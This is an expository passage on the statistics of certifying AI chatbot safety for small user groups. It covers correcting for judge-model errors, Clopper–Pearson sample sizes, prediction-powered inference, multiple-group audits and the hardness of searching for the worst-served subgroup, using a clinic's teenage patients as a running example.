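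### Measured scores and assumed exposure

Some benchmarks also estimate how many people a model's failures affect. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, built a proof of concept for US teenagers' mental health. They wrote scenarios, ran three chatbot models on them, and had another model score the responses on a scale of counselling skills. These scores are measurements, but the scoring model's ratings exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

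The exposure figures have much weaker support. Yu and colleagues started with an estimate that 5.4 million US teenagers have used generative AI for mental health advice. They assumed how often those teenagers do so each month and divided the conversations among chatbots using estimates of each one's reach. They also used the share of teenagers who experience a problem as a proxy for how often it comes up in conversation. They multiplied these figures to estimate monthly interactions, then weighted the result by severity and by how far the responses fell short to get a "burden" of potential harm. Here are their results for two models in scenarios about suicide attempts that led to injury, with the burden per interaction added.

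| Figure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated below "Good" | 12.5% | 12.5% | Measured |
| Share of platform use | 59% | 3% | Estimated |
| Monthly interactions | 46,200 | 2,300 | Calculated from assumptions |
| Burden | 15,900 | 1,200 | Calculated from scores and assumptions |
| Burden per interaction | 0.34 | 0.52 | Burden divided by interactions |

Yu and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's burden was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, but the whole difference comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's assumed popularity. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse per interaction. A regulator deciding which product to investigate first might reasonably use the total burden, whereas a clinic choosing a model needs the rate per interaction. The figures for a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, are inconsistent. The paper's formula gives about 7,800 monthly interactions for the model's estimated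 10% share, but the paper lists 14,000. Yu and colleagues warn that the burden estimates neither the number of people harmed nor the probability of harm.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even the measured rates depend on the judge. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses it correctly passes. If the true failure rate is p, the rate that the evaluator observes is, on average,

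observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

The first part counts real failures and the second counts false alarms. Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models that act as judges. Suppose the judge flags 3% of the assistant's responses to teenagers. If its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.98, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%, and about two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

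If the specificity is 0.96, the formula gives −1.3%. A judge with that specificity would flag 4% of responses if the assistant never failed, so flagging 3% is no evidence of failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to a judge of scientific reviews and sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for an estimate, but a zero doesn't prove that the clinic's assistant is safe, because a small number of real failures may be undetectable among the judge's false alarms.

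A difference of two percentage points in specificity can therefore change whether the assistant seems to meet a 1% limit, and measuring specificity that precisely takes many human labels. Suppose pediatricians find 300 responses acceptable and the judge wrongly flags six of them. The estimated specificity is 98%, but a 95% interval runs from about 95.7% to 99.3%. Even if the 3% and the sensitivity were exact, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.9%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Under their formula, nearly all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity when failures are rare, so most of the human labels should go to acceptable responses.

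A single figure for agreement can't replace sensitivity and specificity. In the tests by Mock and colleagues, the judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of 612 cases, but most of those cases concerned whether a criterion applied at all. In the 58 cases where both rated the response itself, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians agreed with each other less, at 0.55, so their ratings are an uncertain standard for checking a judge.

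A judge that is less accurate for one dialect can create a disparity between groups or hide one, as these invented figures show.

| Users | True failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 1% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 2.8% |
| Dialect, with more false alarms | 1% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 4.8% |
| Dialect, with more missed harm | 3% | 0.30 | 0.98 | 2.8% |

When the judge raises more false alarms on dialect, the assistant seems to treat dialect speakers much worse even though it treats everyone alike, and when the judge misses more harm in dialect, a real threefold difference disappears from the results. The correction recovers the true rates only if the evaluator measures the judge's accuracy separately for each group. Using the accuracy figures for standard English for everyone would put the dialect speakers' failure rate at 3.5% in the first case and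 1.1% in the second.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between models. A judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is zero if the judge is no better than chance. On biology questions, this value for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one correction for both models could produce a confident but wrong ranking. Fiedler did not compare groups of users, but the same algebra applies to them.

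### Judges across languages and dialects

Researchers have rarely checked how accurate model judges are outside English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned model judges. Only 33 used them in multilingual work or for languages with little training data, and four of those used them to judge safety or toxicity. The survey reports inconsistent results and widespread reliance on a single judge model.

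A judge may also mistake a useless response for a safe one. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages, rates safety separately from language quality, because a response can avoid harmful content and still be incoherent or in the wrong language. Such a response would not help a teenager in crisis.

The clearest figures on dialects come from older work on social media posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human labellers were part of the cause, since they marked fewer of these tweets as offensive once they knew the likely dialect. An evaluator who calibrates a judge against biased human labels will carry that bias into the correction. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites more recent evidence that suggests a smaller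 gap. Reward models, which score responses during training, were about 4% less accurate on average for African American Language.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups and found no significant difference between groups in any of 21 tests, after correction for multiple testing. In the dataset with the largest gap, the model disagreed with Black labellers 38% of the time and with labellers from other ethnic groups 23 to 30% of the time. But the study compared groups of people who labelled the text, not groups of people who wrote it, so the result has little bearing on whether a judge misreads a teenager's dialect.

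The clinic can't use a figure from any of this work for its own patients. Pediatricians who understand how those patients write would need to label a sample of the assistant's responses to them. The sample has to include responses that the judge passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but none of the harm that the judge missed.

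## How many tests does a guarantee for one group need?

Suppose the clinic's pediatricians agree to label the assistant's responses to teenage patients, and the clinic has to decide how many to give them. To claim a failure rate below 1%, the clinic needs at least 299 tests, and 299 is enough only if the assistant passes them all. Even a good assistant will fail occasionally, so a realistic plan includes more tests to allow for some failures.

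### When some tests fail

The standard method is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of n independent tests fail. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(n − i), summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%, because with any higher rate a result this good would be rarer still. When k is 0, only (1 − p)^n remains, which is the zero-failure formula. deVadoss writes the same bound as Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k), a function that most spreadsheets include.

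One failure in 299 tests raises the bound from 1.0% to 1.58%. To allow for failures and still keep the bound below 1%, the clinic has to plan a larger test from the start. The table gives the smallest test for each number of permitted failures, and the chance that an assistant with a given true failure rate would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
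|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 76% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 93% |
| 12 | 1,941 | 82% | over 99.9% |

All four test plans give the same 95% confidence, but they differ in power, which is the chance that a safe assistant passes. Under the 299-test plan, an assistant that fails half as often as the clinic allows would be rejected more than 75% of the time. Failing this plan is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is unsafe.

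The clinic has to choose a row before testing. If it ran 299 tests and extended to 473 whenever it saw one failure, an assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Comparing two assistants takes even more tests. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. So the clinic could have enough data to certify one assistant but too little to show that it is safer than another.

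### The price of a small group

All these tests have to come from the group. In October 2026, deVadoss calculated how many tests an auditor needs when sampling uniformly from everyone's traffic. He set a 5% limit on the failure rate and a 2.5% risk of wrongly certifying a group at that limit. A group with a true failure rate of 2% then needs 312 tests to have an 80% chance of passing, and it passes if at most eight of them fail. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, it supplies one test in a hundred, so the auditor needs 312/0.01 = 31,200 tests in total.

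He also calculated how easily an ordinary audit would miss a problem. In his example, the system fails 15% of the time for the group, three times the limit, and 2% of the time for everyone else. The auditor tests 400 cases from all users and certifies the system if at most 11 fail.

| Group's share of traffic | Chance that the overall audit passes | Total sample needed for 312 tests of the group |
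|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.849 | 31,200 |
| 2% | 0.801 | 15,600 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 6,240 |
| 10% | 0.330 | 3,120 |
| 20% | 0.042 | 1,560 |

A larger overall audit makes matters worse for the smallest group. When the group's share is 1%, the system is almost certain to pass an audit of 1,600 tests, because the overall failure rate is below 5%. deVadoss concludes that an ordinary audit is no evidence at all about such a group, which is only slightly too strong. An audit of 400 tests would include about four from the group, and four clean results would rule out only failure rates above 60%.

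These calculations are exact, but the rates are invented. Whatever the rates are, the total number of tests is the number needed from the group divided by the group's share. The totals are also averages, so a uniform sample of 31,200 has about an even chance of containing fewer than 312 cases from the group. The auditor would need about 34,200 to be 95% sure of getting at least 312.

OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, so getting 312 tests from these messages would take about 624,000 uniformly sampled messages. If teenagers send 2% of the messages with these signs, getting 312 tests for teenagers in crisis would take about 31 million. The clinic's limit of 1% is stricter and requires 1,941 tests if the true rate is 0.5%, as the first table shows. To run that many tests for each group, a company sampling from all its users would need about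 97,000 conversations for teenagers and about 3.9 million messages for people with suicidal thoughts.

### Sampling the group directly

Most of that work goes into finding the group. Pediatricians need to read only 312 conversations, rather than 31,200, if someone can pick out the ones that involve teenagers. A clinic with dates of birth on file can draw those 312 at random from its teenage patients' conversations, and the exact bound applies unchanged.

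This works only if the list is complete and accurate, and a list from an age detector may not be. The clinic also needs enough teenage conversations, and a small clinic might not have 1,941 of them in the six months its certificate is meant to last.

### Testing risky conversations more often

The clinic can also oversample risky conversations and correct for it, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose a detector marks 5% of teenagers' conversations as risky, and the assistant fails in 10% of those and 0.1% of the rest. If the clinic takes a third of its tests from the risky conversations and then weights the results from each part by its true share of conversations, 1,000 tests estimate the teenagers' overall failure rate about as precisely as 2,900 drawn uniformly. Every conversation must have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

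A more precise estimate doesn't always give a better guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to the weighted result, which isn't a simple count of failures, and the usual interval for a weighted average is only approximate when failures are few. The clinic can keep an exact guarantee by computing separate bounds for risky and ordinary conversations, splitting the 5% risk of error between them, and averaging the bounds according to each part's share. But if 300 risky and 300 ordinary conversations produce no failures, this gives an upper limit of 1.2%, compared with 0.5% for 600 uniformly drawn tests with no failures. Weighted sampling is therefore most useful for measuring a failure rate and can weaken the guarantee when the clinic expects no failures.

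Researchers apply the same idea to a model's replies, for example by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. Nazeri and colleagues classify this work as estimation without a theoretical guarantee.

### Adding cheap labels from a judge model

A judge model can label every response for almost nothing, but its mistakes bias the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many judge labels with a small random sample of expert labels. One version of the estimate is

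expert rate in the sample + w × (judge's rate over all responses − judge's rate in the sample),

where w controls how much the judge counts. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses to teenagers. Pediatricians label a random 500 and find five failures, or 1%, while the judge flags 4% of the same 500. The sample evidently contained more suspicious responses than usual, so its 1% is probably a little high. With w at 0.3, the estimate falls to 0.7%.

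The judge's errors appear in both of its rates and cancel on average. As *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains, extra judge labels can therefore make an estimate more precise without biasing it. The cases the experts label must be a random sample, because if the pediatricians chose the interesting ones, the errors might not cancel.

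Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many expert labels this saves. Let n* be the number of expert labels the clinic would need without a judge, N the number of judge labels, and R² the share of the variation in expert labels that the judge's labels predict. Rearranged, Kim's formula for the number of expert labels still needed is

n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

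If R² is 0.7, 2,000 judge labels reduce the number of expert labels needed from 200 to 65. Each additional judge label helps less, and n never falls below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. When the judge is more reliable on some kinds of response than others, Kim recommends having the experts label more of the kinds the judge handles badly. In Kim's examples, this took up to 12.9% fewer expert labels than sampling every kind at the same rate.

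Many judges cannot reach an R² of 0.7 when failures are rare. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98, R² is only about 0.22 if the assistant fails 1% of the time. Even with unlimited judge labels, the pediatricians would still have to provide 78% as many labels as they would without the judge. With w set to 1, the judge's false alarms would make the estimate considerably less precise than one based on the expert labels alone.

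Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of expert labels by more than half. Here the judge errs on about 2.2% of responses and the assistant on about 1%, so this limit applies.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reaches a similar view from simulations. He suggests using a judge only if its R² is at least 0.4, and considers a judge with an R² below 0.2 too poor to use. He also found that high agreement between judge and experts doesn't make it safe to run statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

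The usual form of prediction-powered inference gives an approximate guarantee, because its intervals assume that averages follow a bell curve. Arawjo's software needs at least 15 expert labels to report a result, but that minimum is far too low for rare failures. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, a sample of 15 labels has an 86% chance of containing no failures. In that case, the clinic learns nothing about how often the judge catches them.

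Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test specifically for certification. It uses expert labels to estimate the judge's error rates, converts the limit on true failures into a limit on flags, and tightens that limit to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. Their theorem lets the risk of false certification exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the data grow, which is weaker than the finite-sample control they promise in their summary. Part of that amount depends on how many failures the experts have labelled, which would be about five in 500 responses with a 1% failure rate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a remedy.

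They also show that their test is more powerful than expert labels alone only when the judge's (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² exceeds a measure of the noise the judge adds. For the clinic's judge, with a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the squared term is 0.61 and the noise measure is about 4.5. The clinic would therefore do better to use only the pediatricians' labels, with the exact bound. Lee and colleagues likewise found that their corrected judge beats human labels only under some conditions.

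### Borrowing from similar groups

A multilevel model reduces the number of tests needed by assuming that groups resemble one another. It treats each group's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, estimates that distribution from all the groups, and moves each group's estimated rate toward the average. The estimates for groups with little data move the most.

Suppose the average failure rate estimated from the other groups is 1%, and the model gives that average the weight of 100 tests. If two of the clinic's 20 tests on sixteen-year-olds fail, the raw rate is 10%, but the pooled estimate is (2 + 1)/(20 + 100) = 2.5%. The pooled estimate is better if the two failures were bad luck, but if the assistant really does fail sixteen-year-olds 10% of the time, it is only a quarter of the true rate.

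Pooling is useful for deciding which groups to test next, but it can't replace the exact bound, because its accuracy for any one group depends on how similar that group is to the others. The clinic is asking about teenagers because they might differ from the other groups.

### One prompt or many

Each test counted so far uses a new prompt and one reply. A company could instead send the same prompt 299 times. If every reply were acceptable, it could claim with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on that prompt less than 1% of the time, but it would have learned nothing about other prompts.

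Nazeri and colleagues study this narrower problem. Besides sampling replies, they search through possible ones, starting with partial replies that are likely and that produce internal states in the model similar to those of known harmful replies. The combined probability of the harmful replies they find can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound with no sampling error. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, random sampling found no harmful replies and gave an interval from zero to about 5% for the probability of harm. With the same amount of computation, the search gave a lower bound of 4 in 10 million.

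That result shows that the model can fail, but the search doesn't supply the upper bound that a certificate of safety needs. The judge in this experiment was only a list of forbidden words, so it would count a refusal that mentioned one of them as harmful. The clinic's claim is about a distribution of prompts, a case that Nazeri and colleagues leave to future work.

A company with a budget of 300 replies might compromise by asking 30 questions ten times each. How much this tells the clinic depends on whether failures cluster. If the assistant either always or never fails on a given question, the 300 replies are worth only 30 tests, and a clean result gives a limit of 9.5% instead of 1.0%. Kaur uses a standard correction for the cases in between, the design effect:

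1 + (r − 1) × ρ,

where r is the number of replies per question and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two replies to the same question. With ten replies and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 replies carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting this reduced number into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent tests, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

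To bound the teenagers' overall failure rate, the company should therefore ask as many different questions as it can, once each. A stronger claim, such as "on 99% of teenagers' questions, the assistant fails less than 1% of the time", requires repeated replies to each question, because a single reply would usually not reveal that the assistant fails on a question one time in 20. Testing this claim would take about 299 replies to each of 299 questions, or roughly 89,000 replies, even before allowing for errors in the verdict on each question.

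### Whole conversations

If the clinic's claim is about conversations, each test has to be a whole conversation. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation as a failure if any reply gives away the dangerous information a simulated attacker wants. The attacker's questions may depend on one another and on the model's earlier replies, but the exact bound still applies because the researchers draw each conversation separately and count it once.

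They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of a harmful goal and a way of choosing questions. That is enough to show that a model is dangerous. For DeepSeek-R1, the median lower bound on the failure rate in one set of cybercrime tests was 72%. But 50 conversations are too few to show that a model is safe. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on chemical and biological topics, but its median interval still ran from 0.1% to 10.6%, the interval for one failure in 50. Even with no failures, the upper limit of their two-sided interval would be 7.1%.

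These bounds apply only to conversations built from questions about a harmful goal, so the clinic would have to sample its own patients' conversations. It would need the same 299 clean tests for a limit of 1%, but a pediatrician would take much longer to read each one.

Conversations with the same patient can also cluster. If 30 teenagers supply ten conversations each, the clinic has the same problem as the company that asks 30 questions ten times. Sampling one conversation from each patient avoids this problem but changes the result to a failure rate for the average patient, in which a teenager who writes every night counts the same as one who wrote once.

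## Can one audit cover groups chosen after training?

The clinic's tests cover only its own teenage patients. Later customers may ask the company about other groups, such as pregnant women or Portuguese speakers. The company would like to draw one large sample of conversations, pay experts to judge it once, and use the results to answer every later question. It can, but the sample it needs depends on what it knows about the groups beforehand. It may know only how small they could be, have a list of candidates, or have to search for the groups.

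### Every group above a minimum size

A group's failure rate can't exceed p/m, where p is the overall failure rate and m is the group's mass, so an upper bound on p also limits the failure rate of every group. Suppose experts find no failures in 29,956 conversations drawn at random from all users. The company can claim with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is at most 0.01%. With the same confidence, it can claim that any group with at least 1% of conversations has a failure rate of at most 0.01%/1% = 1%.

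The claim covers every group with at least 1% of conversations at once, because it can be wrong only if the single bound on p is wrong. This includes any such group that a critic picks after studying the results. The audit doesn't require labeling which conversations belong to which group, and it needs no more conversations than testing one 1% group by uniform sampling, which would take about 29,900 conversations to find 299 from the group.

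The drawback is that a failure in any group raises the bound for every group. Suppose the assistant fails 0.1% of the time for every group, well within the clinic's limit of 1%. A sample of 30,000 messages will contain about 30 failures, which puts the upper bound at 0.136% for the overall failure rate and 13.6% for a group that sends 1% of messages. To certify that every group of that size meets the clinic's limit, the company needs an overall rate below 1 in 10,000. To cover teenagers in crisis, who send perhaps one message in 100,000, it would need a rate below 1 in 10 million and about 30 million tests without a failure.

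The limit p/m is a special case of a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst share m of cases. Here a failure is a loss of 1 and any other outcome is a loss of 0. If 0.01% of conversations fail, the worst 1% of conversations includes all the failures, so its average loss is 1%. No group that makes up 1% of conversations can have a higher failure rate.

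*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) lowers the limit on a group's average loss by restricting how people may define the group. It considers only groups defined by a chosen set of attributes Z, such as age and language. μ(Z) is the average loss among people with the same values of Z. Among groups that Z can define and that make up at least a share m of the population, the highest average loss is the average of μ(Z) over the share m of people for whom μ(Z) is highest.

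In the first example, the failure rates were 20% for teenagers, 0.5% for everyone else and 0.89% overall. The p/m limit allows a group with 10% of conversations a failure rate of up to 8.9%. If only age can define a group, the worst group of that size consists of all the teenagers and enough adults to fill the other 8%. Its failure rate is (2% × 20% + 8% × 0.5%)/10% = 4.4%. Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation to find the smallest group size at which the worst case is still acceptable. With a limit of 1%, that size is 78% of conversations here, a clear sign that the assistant is unsafe for some smaller group.

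This tighter limit requires an estimate of μ(Z), because each conversation has a single outcome rather than a rate. Li and colleagues use part of the data to train a model that predicts the loss from Z. They use the rest to estimate the worst-case average, with a correction for the model's errors. The estimate still depends on the model's accuracy. If its predictions don't reflect that fifteen-year-olds who write in slang get worse answers, the estimate may be too low for them. They apply the method to a predictor of warfarin doses and to CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

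Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) bound conditional value at risk for language models in *Prompt Risk Control*. They score a model's responses under each of several candidate system prompts, for instance from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and use the scores to compute an upper bound on the whole distribution. They then average that bound over the worst share of responses and keep the prompts whose average is low enough. They tested the method on open models with up to 40 billion parameters, on tasks including chat and summarizing patients' questions. By the argument above, a limit on the average toxicity of the worst 2% of responses also limits the average toxicity for every group that receives at least 2% of all responses.

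Whether an audit protects every group depends partly on what it measures. One of Zollo and colleagues' examples requires at least 92.5% of responses to score below 0.05 for toxicity. Like a chance constraint in training, this limits only how often responses miss the threshold, so one group could receive all of the bad ones.

### A list fixed in advance

If the company can list the groups that customers might ask about, it can give each one a separate bound. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk of error by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups and a total risk of 5%, each group gets a risk of 0.005%. Solving 0.99^n = 0.00005 gives 986 clean tests per group instead of 299. The chance that any of the 1,000 claims is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the groups overlap.

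| Groups on the list | Clean tests needed in each group for a limit of 1% | Average total sample if the smallest group has 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 29,900 |
| 10 | 528 | 52,800 |
| 1,000 | 986 | 98,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 | 167,300 |

Auditing a long list of groups therefore takes surprisingly little extra data, but auditing a small group takes a lot. deVadoss reaches the same conclusion but adds that the list must be final before the audit.

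The list helps the company only if the audit finds failures. If it finds none, 29,956 clean conversations certify every group with at least 1% of traffic without the list. But if the assistant fails adults 0.5% of the time and never fails teenagers, the clinic can rely on 986 clean conversations with teenagers, even though the overall failure rate is too high to certify that group.

*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which deals with clinical predictions, shows how much correcting for many simultaneous claims can raise the error bound for a small group. One group had 42 cases and no errors. An ordinary 95% bound on its error rate would be 6.9%, but the corrected bound was 21.6%. The method withholds a certificate from any group whose bound is too high. Its certificate for the whole population can still be valid, because the correction covers that claim too.

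### Using the overlap between groups

Bonferroni treats 1,000 groups as 1,000 separate chances to be wrong. In practice, "teenagers" and "teenage girls" share many conversations, and their estimated rates tend to be too high or too low together. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap, a method of resampling data, to measure this overlap. For an upper limit on failure rates, their audit works as follows:

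1. Calculate each group's failure rate in the audit sample of n conversations.
2. Draw n conversations from that sample with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Recalculate every group's rate and find how far it has fallen below the original. Multiply each fall by a weight that depends on the group's size, and record the largest result.
3. Repeat this several hundred times, and let t be the value that 95% of the recorded results do not exceed.
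4. Add a margin based on t to each group's original rate.

The weights prevent tiny groups, whose rates jump about wildly, from determining t for everyone. In the version that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin for a group with share P of the sample is

t × σ × max(P, p₀)^(3/2) / P²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the losses in the whole sample and p₀ is a size that the auditor chooses. With p₀ at 1%, the margin is 5tσ for a group with 4% of the sample, 10tσ for one with 1%, and 40tσ for one with 0.5%. Below p₀, halving a group's size quadruples its margin.

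The method also works for infinite families of groups with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can divide in every possible way. Age ranges have a VC dimension of 2, because no range can include ages 13 and 17 but leave out 15. If the auditor fixes "all age ranges" as the family, the clinic can look at the results, choose 14 to 16, and still rely on the bound. The family of all conceivable groups has an infinite VC dimension, because whichever cases fail, it includes a group made up of exactly those cases.

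Cherian and Candès prove that, as the sample grows, all the bounds hold at once with the stated confidence, but they can fall short of it in finite samples. In their simulations, bounds that should all have held in 90% of trials did so in 81 to 87% with 200 data points and in 88 to 91% with 1,600. In the worst case, at least one bound failed in 19% of trials instead of 10%, though Cherian and Candès call the gap at small sample sizes minimal.

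Rare failures cause a more serious problem. If the audit sample contains no failures, neither does any resample, so every fall in step 2 is zero. The method then adds no margin and would certify a failure rate of zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring some variation in the losses, but a safe assistant might produce an audit with no failures. In that case, the company should use exact bounds with a Bonferroni correction.

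Newer methods don't remove this difficulty entirely. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) presents a method that runs faster because it avoids resampling, but the method still relies on large-sample approximations. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also describes the bootstrap as unreliable for extremely small samples. It instead combines a Bayesian model with concentration bounds, which limit how far an average is likely to differ from its true value.

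### Certifying and flagging

An auditor may want to certify safe groups or flag unsafe ones. Cherian and Candès use different error standards for the two tasks because a false certificate does more harm than a false alarm. For certificates, they limit the chance that even one is false. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. If an auditor flags 50 groups and controls this rate at 10%, about five of the flags may be mistaken.

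The auditor controls the false discovery rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each group, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if the group's rate were within the limit. The auditor then sorts the K groups from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most i × 10%/K, and flags that group and all those before it.

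Cherian and Candès applied both methods to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Using 6,781 records, they looked for groups in which COMPAS labelled people who did not reoffend as high-risk at least 5 percentage points more often than average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk, they also certified with 90% confidence that African-American defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. By this second measure, they flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for unusually low reoffending rates. The groups that look badly treated therefore depend on the measure, which the auditor has to choose because statistical corrections don't determine it.

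Failing to flag a group doesn't certify it, because a small group may have too little data for either. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) uses 158 groups fixed in advance to compare two models that predict deaths in intensive care. It applies a Romano–Wolf correction, which also relies on the bootstrap but tests the strongest result first and then relaxes the threshold for the remaining groups. The test data covered about 50,000 admissions, but only one group, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had both a statistically distinguishable result and enough data. The group with the highest estimated vulnerability, cardiac patients aged 80 or over, had too little data.

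### When the deployment distribution changes

A new clinic may have a different mix of conversations rather than a new group. Cherian and Candès extend their audit to this case by giving each conversation a weight h instead of simply counting it in or out. The disparity becomes

ε(h) = E[(L − θ) × h] / E[h],

where L is the loss and θ is the target. To adjust for a new mix of severity strata, for example, the auditor would set h to each stratum's new share divided by its old one.

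Cherian and Candès's bounds can hold for infinitely many smooth weightings at once. In a simulation with 1,000 data points, they used prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time on average. Under one such weighting, the lower bound on this coverage was 84.0%. A six-point margin is tolerable for prediction intervals, but it is too wide for the clinic to establish a failure rate below 1%.

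Another approach considers every distribution within a fixed distance of the original. Kang, Li and colleagues use the Hellinger distance in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They compute the worst average loss within the chosen distance and test the method on classifiers with six fairness datasets.

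This works poorly for small groups, because a group that makes up a fraction m of the population is at a Hellinger distance of √(1 − √m) from the whole population. For teenagers, with 2% of conversations, the distance is 0.93. A certificate that holds for every shift of up to 0.3 would cover only groups with at least 83% of conversations. Kang and colleagues also consider only distributions in which each outcome is equally common in every sensitive group, a condition that the clinic's patients may not meet.

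### Searching for the worst group

A regulator may want to know whether a model serves any group badly, without having a particular group in mind. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, explain why checking a few familiar categories isn't enough. For example, in a population evenly divided by race and sex, a classifier could accept only black men and white women. It would accept half of each sex and half of each race, yet reject every black woman and every white man.

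Checking every combination is difficult for computational rather than statistical reasons. Suppose the company records 60 yes-or-no facts about each user, and any subset of them can define a group. That makes more than a quintillion groups. The Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean tests needed per group only to 4,437, but no computer could examine all the groups one by one.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. In that problem, a program receives labelled examples and has to find a rule, from a fixed class, that predicts the labels better than guessing, even if no rule in the class predicts them perfectly. If a classifier accepts members of some group unusually often or rarely, membership of that group helps predict its decisions. A program that can find such rules can also find such groups, and vice versa.

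Computer scientists believe this learning problem has no efficient general solution, even for simple rules such as combinations of yes-or-no facts. The equivalence theorem covers classifiers that accept half of all cases, so it doesn't directly show how hard it is to find groups with rare failures. It also applies to the worst case, and ordinary learning programs often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes in a dataset on communities and crime. An auditor can use new data to confirm a bad group found by such a search, but a search that finds none may have missed one.

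Results for particular distributions are mixed. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) studies features that follow a bell curve and groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the centre, so that the group contains exactly half the population, the paper's algorithm finds nearly the worst group in polynomial time for any fixed level of precision. This result doesn't cover a group as small as teenagers with 2% of conversations. If the boundary can be anywhere, a standard assumption in cryptography implies that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee, even if it only has to report whether an unfair group exists.

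The clinic doesn't face this problem because it has already named its group, so the company only has to count the failures among teenagers and apply the corrected bound. The company would have to search the groups to claim that no group does badly, or to run the bootstrap audit, which finds the largest result over all groups in every resample.

Kearns and colleagues' definition of fairness is also lenient towards small groups. It limits the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of conversations. If teenagers have 2% of conversations and a failure rate of 20%, compared with 0.89% overall, the product is 0.38%, so an auditor who allowed 1% would not flag this disparity.

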